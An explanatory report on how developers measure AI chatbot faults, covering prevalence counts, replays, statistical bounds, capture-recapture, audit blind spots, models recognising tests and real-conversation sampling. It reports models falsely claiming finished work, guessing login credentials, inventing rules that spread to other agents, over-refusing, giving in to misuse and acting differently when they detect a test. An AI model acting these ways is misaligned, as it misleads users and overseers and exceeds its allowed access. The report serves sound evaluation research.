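The first was a prevalence count. During the week of 26 January 2026, Anthropic was running an A/B test of Opus 4.5 against Opus 4.6. It took the test conversations that users had rated or filters had flagged and estimated how many contained each kind of fault.

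In the other, researchers replayed conversations in which two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had shown one of the faults. They had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each write a new answer five times and checked how often the original fault came back.

Opus 4.6 misstated completed work more often than Opus 4.5 in the prevalence count but less often in the replay. It also gave in to improper requests less often than Opus 4.5 in the count, but showed no improvement in the replay.

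Both results on misstated work could be correct, because the number of misstatements also depends on how often a model reports finishing a task. In a made-up example with 1,000 rated or flagged conversations per model, Opus 4.5 reports finishing a task in 200 conversations and misstates the result in 20 of them. Opus 4.6 attempts more, reports finishing a task in 400 and misstates the result in 32. Its reports are more reliable, since 8% are wrong instead of 10%, but 3.2% of all its conversations contain a false report, compared with 2% for Opus 4.5.

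Users also influence which conversations are counted. Someone who waited an hour for a large piece of work may be more inclined to rate a false report than someone who lost a minute. If users give Opus 4.6 bigger jobs, its failures could be overrepresented among the ratings even if they are no more common than the other model's. Randomly assigning users to the two models does not prevent this, because users choose whether to rate after seeing the answers.

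The replay avoids that problem by giving both models the same conversations, but an older model had failed in all of them. The replay can show that Opus 4.6 avoids old mistakes, but it misses any new mistakes the model makes in other situations. Anthropic left the two older models out of the comparison because choosing conversations in which they had failed would have biased their results.

In the replay, Anthropic also often could not score an answer if the model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the original model had. Suppose Opus 4.5 attempts 100 tasks immediately and misstates something in 50. Opus 4.6 uses a tool first in 60 of the tasks, which go unscored, and misstates something in 12 of the other 40. Its measured rate would be 30%, compared with 50% for Opus 4.5. But if it later misstated something in 42 of the unscored tasks, its real rate would be 54%.

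For improper requests, the long conversation itself probably matters. In the replay, Opus 4.6 continues a conversation in which an older model has already been giving in to the user. In the A/B test, Opus 4.6 wrote its own earlier replies and may have held firm from the start, leading the user to give up or change the subject.

Anthropic had not fully checked the automated judgments for some of the categories. Opus 4.5 also made the final decision on which faults to include in the prevalence count, so it was judging its own answers as well as its successor's. There is no evidence that this changed the result, but a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

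The prevalence count is closer to what users experienced, and the replay is a cleaner comparison of the models on known problems. Neither test shows how often Opus 4.6 tells an ordinary user that a task is finished when it isn't. Anthropic could measure that by taking a random sample of all conversations in which Claude said it had finished something and comparing each claim with the record of what it did.

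### How much a clean result rules out

A test that finds no cases of a fault does not show that the fault never happens. If a fault occurs with probability p in each of n independent random trials, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the value of p that makes this chance 5% as an upper bound, with 95% confidence. Solving for it gives:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 2,900 trials and no cases, the upper bound is about 0.1%, so a developer could not rule out any rate below that. At a rate of 0.1%, a fault in a product with a million conversations a day would affect 1,000 of them.

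Rarer faults are easier to miss. If a fault's true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 75% chance that 2,900 trials would contain no cases. A developer would need 600,000 trials without a fault to lower the upper bound to one in 200,000, the lowest rate that OpenAI expects its simulation of real conversations to measure.

These figures also hold only if the judge detects every case. If it detects only half, the upper bound doubles, so 2,900 trials with no detected cases would rule out only rates above about 0.2%.

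The formula does not give an upper bound for real use when applied to Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 5, because the audit's sessions, about 2,900 in all, were not a random sample of real use. People wrote most of the roughly 1,450 scenarios, many of them to provoke bad behaviour, and the company ran each scenario twice. If both runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 1,450 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.2% even for scenarios of that kind.

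Anthropic also had the judge score every session on nearly every kind of behaviour, even those unlikely to come up, so a conversation about someone's savings gets a score for harmful sexual content. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and the company says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. An earlier Claude model that reviewed the assessment wrote that most of the behaviour flagged in the audit had required adversarial prompting. Such faults are probably less common in ordinary use than in the audit, but a fault that appears only after ten hours of work could be more common.

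Results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show how much an evaluation's findings depend on the situations tested. During training, Anthropic used a classifier to look for clear cases in which the model used or searched for login credentials it should not have had. The classifier found none in a fixed set of older training tasks and flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full mix of tasks. Researchers then gave the model tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password. The model tried to guess the credentials every time, as did all the other Claude models they tested.

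The definitions differ somewhat, since guessing "admin" at a login screen is milder than using a colleague's stolen password. Still, a reader who saw only one of the three figures could conclude that the model almost never does this or always does. A user who complained that Claude had tried to guess a password would be describing something that happens reliably in certain circumstances, even though it looks rare in the overall figures.

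### Estimating how many faults remain unseen

A developer could try to estimate the total number of faults from those found by two groups of people, using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In a hypothetical case, staff find 40 different faults in a chatbot and users find 30, with 12 on both lists. Staff have therefore found 12 of the users' 30 faults, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all the faults that exist, the total is:

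40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 58 different faults, counting the 12 shared ones once. That leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has found. Even when the method's assumptions hold, an overlap of only 12 makes the estimated total of 100 uncertain by about 30 either way.

The most important assumption is that the two lists are independent, meaning that a fault on one list is no more likely than any other fault to appear on the second. This assumption fails when staff and users are looking for the same faults. Suppose a post about Claude inventing rules goes viral, and both groups start looking for invented rules. The overlap might rise from 12 to 20 without either list getting longer. The estimated total would then fall to 60 and the estimated number of unseen faults to 10, even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

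Differences between the groups cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If engineers mostly find faults in code and the public mostly finds them in personal conversations, the two groups might have only four faults in common. The formula would then give a total of 300, which could be far too high.

Both groups may also miss the same faults, such as convincing false dates. If there were 500 faults that neither group could notice, the overlap would not change and the estimate would still be 100.

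The calculation also depends on deciding when two reports describe the same fault. An employee's "unrequested scope restriction" may be the same fault as a customer's "it ignored half my instructions". If the developer failed to match three of the 12 shared faults, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

Because of these problems, capture-recapture is not a good way to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release. It could help with a narrower question, such as how many faults remain in one coding tool, if the developer gives two teams the same kinds of task and keeps their findings separate until both have finished. If the teams found few of the same faults, the developer would have a good reason to keep looking.

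### Blind spots in the audit

External evaluators, not Anthropic's own evaluations, caught several recent incidents in which Claude models went beyond the limits of a test. Anthropic says this made it more interested in what its evaluations would and would not catch. Its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 lists seven possible blind spots in its audit.

The audit's invented scenarios may not develop as real ones would, and flaws in the sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the test, can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The audit also includes relatively few very long sessions. When several agents work together, the investigating model plays the other agents, which may not behave as real ones would. Most sessions are in English, so the audit gives too little weight to faults that are more common in other languages. It does not look for subtle misbehaviour after a jailbreak, a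 prompt that gets a model to drop its safeguards. It also has too few impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to search for holes in the sandbox.

Human reports can fill several of these gaps. Employees run long sessions with many agents, which is how the incidents with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview came to light. The dating company Keeper's logs recorded how one agent's invented rule spread to others, and customers around the world use Claude in languages that the audit rarely covers. Human reports are less likely to cover jailbreaks, because someone who has just talked a model out of its safeguards has little reason to tell the developer that it is now behaving oddly.

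A Claude model that reviewed the draft card also found thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviour that rare, and called this an inherent limit of behavioural tests. Anthropic's point holds if the developer samples situations at random, but a scenario designed to make the behaviour likely, such as a login screen with no password, can reveal it in a few attempts. Somebody has to think of the scenario first, and a single report from an employee or customer can be enough to suggest it.

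Using models to judge other models may create a blind spot that is not on the list. Claude Mythos 5 judged the audit of Mythos 5.1 and, with a variant of itself, also acted as the investigator. If Mythos 5 has learned to treat a bad habit as normal, it may not probe for it or mark it down. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. Mythos 5.1 did not judge this audit, but its leniency is a reason to use judges from more than one model family. People who use a chatbot every day are less likely to share its blind spots.

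### When models recognise tests

Sometimes a developer cannot trust a good test result because the model detected that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 about scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model's responses identified the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in similar real situations, and decided not to publish them in full.

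About 6% of Sonnet 5's audit transcripts contained some stated suspicion that it was being tested, generally in the most extreme scenarios. In an unusually blatant fraud scenario, for example, its reasoning included a statement that the environment was simulated. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity on prompts that mentioned testing or monitoring and on matching prompts that did not, then looked for the difference in other transcripts. They also asked the model after a session how likely it was that the session had been a test.

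Measured by either its internal activity or its own ratings, Sonnet 5 was best at telling real sessions from scenarios in which everything was simulated, including the tool results. The two methods gave different results for more realistic tests. The model's internal activity did not distinguish real sessions from scenarios based on them, but its ratings did to some extent. The ratings did not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios that ran on a real computer with working tools. Anthropic concludes that starting from real sessions makes tests more realistic, which seems reasonable, although neither method is very reliable.

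OpenAI has found large differences too. In a 2026 study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought its alignment was being tested. These signs appeared in 26.8% of samples from a set of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. None appeared in ordinary maths and coding tests, yet GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all of those tests when asked. The absence of such signs is therefore weak evidence that a test is realistic.

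The model seemed to rely on simple clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It also took some real conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with a school assignment. Developers probably can't stop the model from ever suspecting a test, but they only need it to be about as suspicious in tests as in real use.

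A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. Anthropic judged that recognising tests had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6, mainly on how willing it was to cooperate with misuse. But if users keep reporting a fault that never appears in tests, the developer should consider whether the model recognises the tests and changes its behaviour in response.

### Measuring behaviour in real conversations

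Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's simulated deployments do this, and so did the study that classified 1.5 million Claude conversations by their potential for disempowerment. Both methods can find faults that no user reported.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a more traditional method, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. A developer that built its tests entirely from complaints would have a similar set. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by at least half between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven, about what chance would produce.

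Thirteen cases are not many, but the result makes sense. A collection of old failures shows whether the new model repeats them, but it contains few of the ordinary situations in which the model might make different mistakes. A developer should keep such a collection to check for old faults, but should not use it to estimate how common a fault will be.

The simulation can also be badly wrong. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI expects to be easier to fix than changes in what users ask. The simulation was more accurate on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour than the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, although it did better where the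 rate had changed a lot.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model launched. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may partly explain this. A rise in complaints after a launch therefore does not prove that the new model caused it, and a developer that measures behaviour once before and once after the launch could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

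The study left out business customers, people who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. A lawyer who uploads a contract and gets a false summary would not appear in the data, so reports from such users remain important even for a developer that samples millions of conversations.

Outside researchers have trouble getting real conversations, which OpenAI says companies usually cannot share. OpenAI's researchers tried using the public dataset WildChat instead, which contains conversations that people agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. They are too inaccurate to settle a dispute over one complaint, but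 an outsider could use them to check whether a developer's published rates are roughly plausible.

### Turning reports into tests and estimates

A developer can also build a test from a session in which somebody noticed a fault. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for destructive actions by having the model continue real Claude Code transcripts. The model starts from a real user's files, instructions and half-finished work, which would be very hard to invent convincingly.

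Anthropic has used real sessions sparingly in its later audits. If the company tests too many versions of one incident, it may fix that incident and little else. A transcript written by an older model also contains choices the new model would not have made, so the new model starts in an unfamiliar position. Varying the task and the starting point should reduce the risk of a narrow fix, but the mismatch between the models is hard to avoid.

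Replaying coding sessions is also risky, because a new model might delete real files or send real messages during the test. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools in an experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' sessions. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before anyone at OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5, the researchers could then use employees' sessions to estimate how often it would misbehave inside the company.

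Developers can also use reports to estimate how common a fault is if they examine unreported conversations as well. In a hypothetical example, users report 10,000 out of a million conversations. Reviewers examine a random 1,000 of these and find a certain fault in 50, which suggests 500 cases among all the reported conversations. They also examine 10,000 of the 990,000 unreported conversations and find the fault in 10, which suggests another 990 cases.

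| | Conversations | Examined | With the fault | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Unreported | 990,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 60 | 1,490 |

The estimated prevalence is about 0.15%. A developer that looked only at reported conversations would have put it at 5%, more than 30 times too high, and missed the two thirds of cases that were in conversations nobody had reported. The reports are still very useful because they supplied 50 of the 60 examples from less than a tenth of the reading. The weakest part of the estimate is the count of 10 unreported cases, which could easily have been five or 18 by chance. Reading more of the unreported conversations would make the estimate more precise.

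None of this shows whether people mind the behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic and slightly more discouraging than its predecessor, but a developer has to ask users whether that is an improvement. Anthropic has interviewed Claude users all over the world, but whether their answers are representative depends on how the company chooses whom to invite and on who agrees to take part.

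Suppose a developer invites 1,000 randomly chosen users to a survey, 200 reply, and 60 of them (30%) say the chatbot is too preachy. The views of the other 800 are unknown, so the true share among the people invited could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Persuading a random 100 of the 800 to answer, perhaps with a small payment, would narrow that range far more than sending the survey to another 1,000 people and getting 200 more replies.

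Interviews can show what people mean by "preachy". One user may be describing an unjustified refusal, another a warning at the end of every answer, and a third a correction they did not want. If the users agree to share their conversations, the developer can define each complaint and count how often it applies in a random sample.
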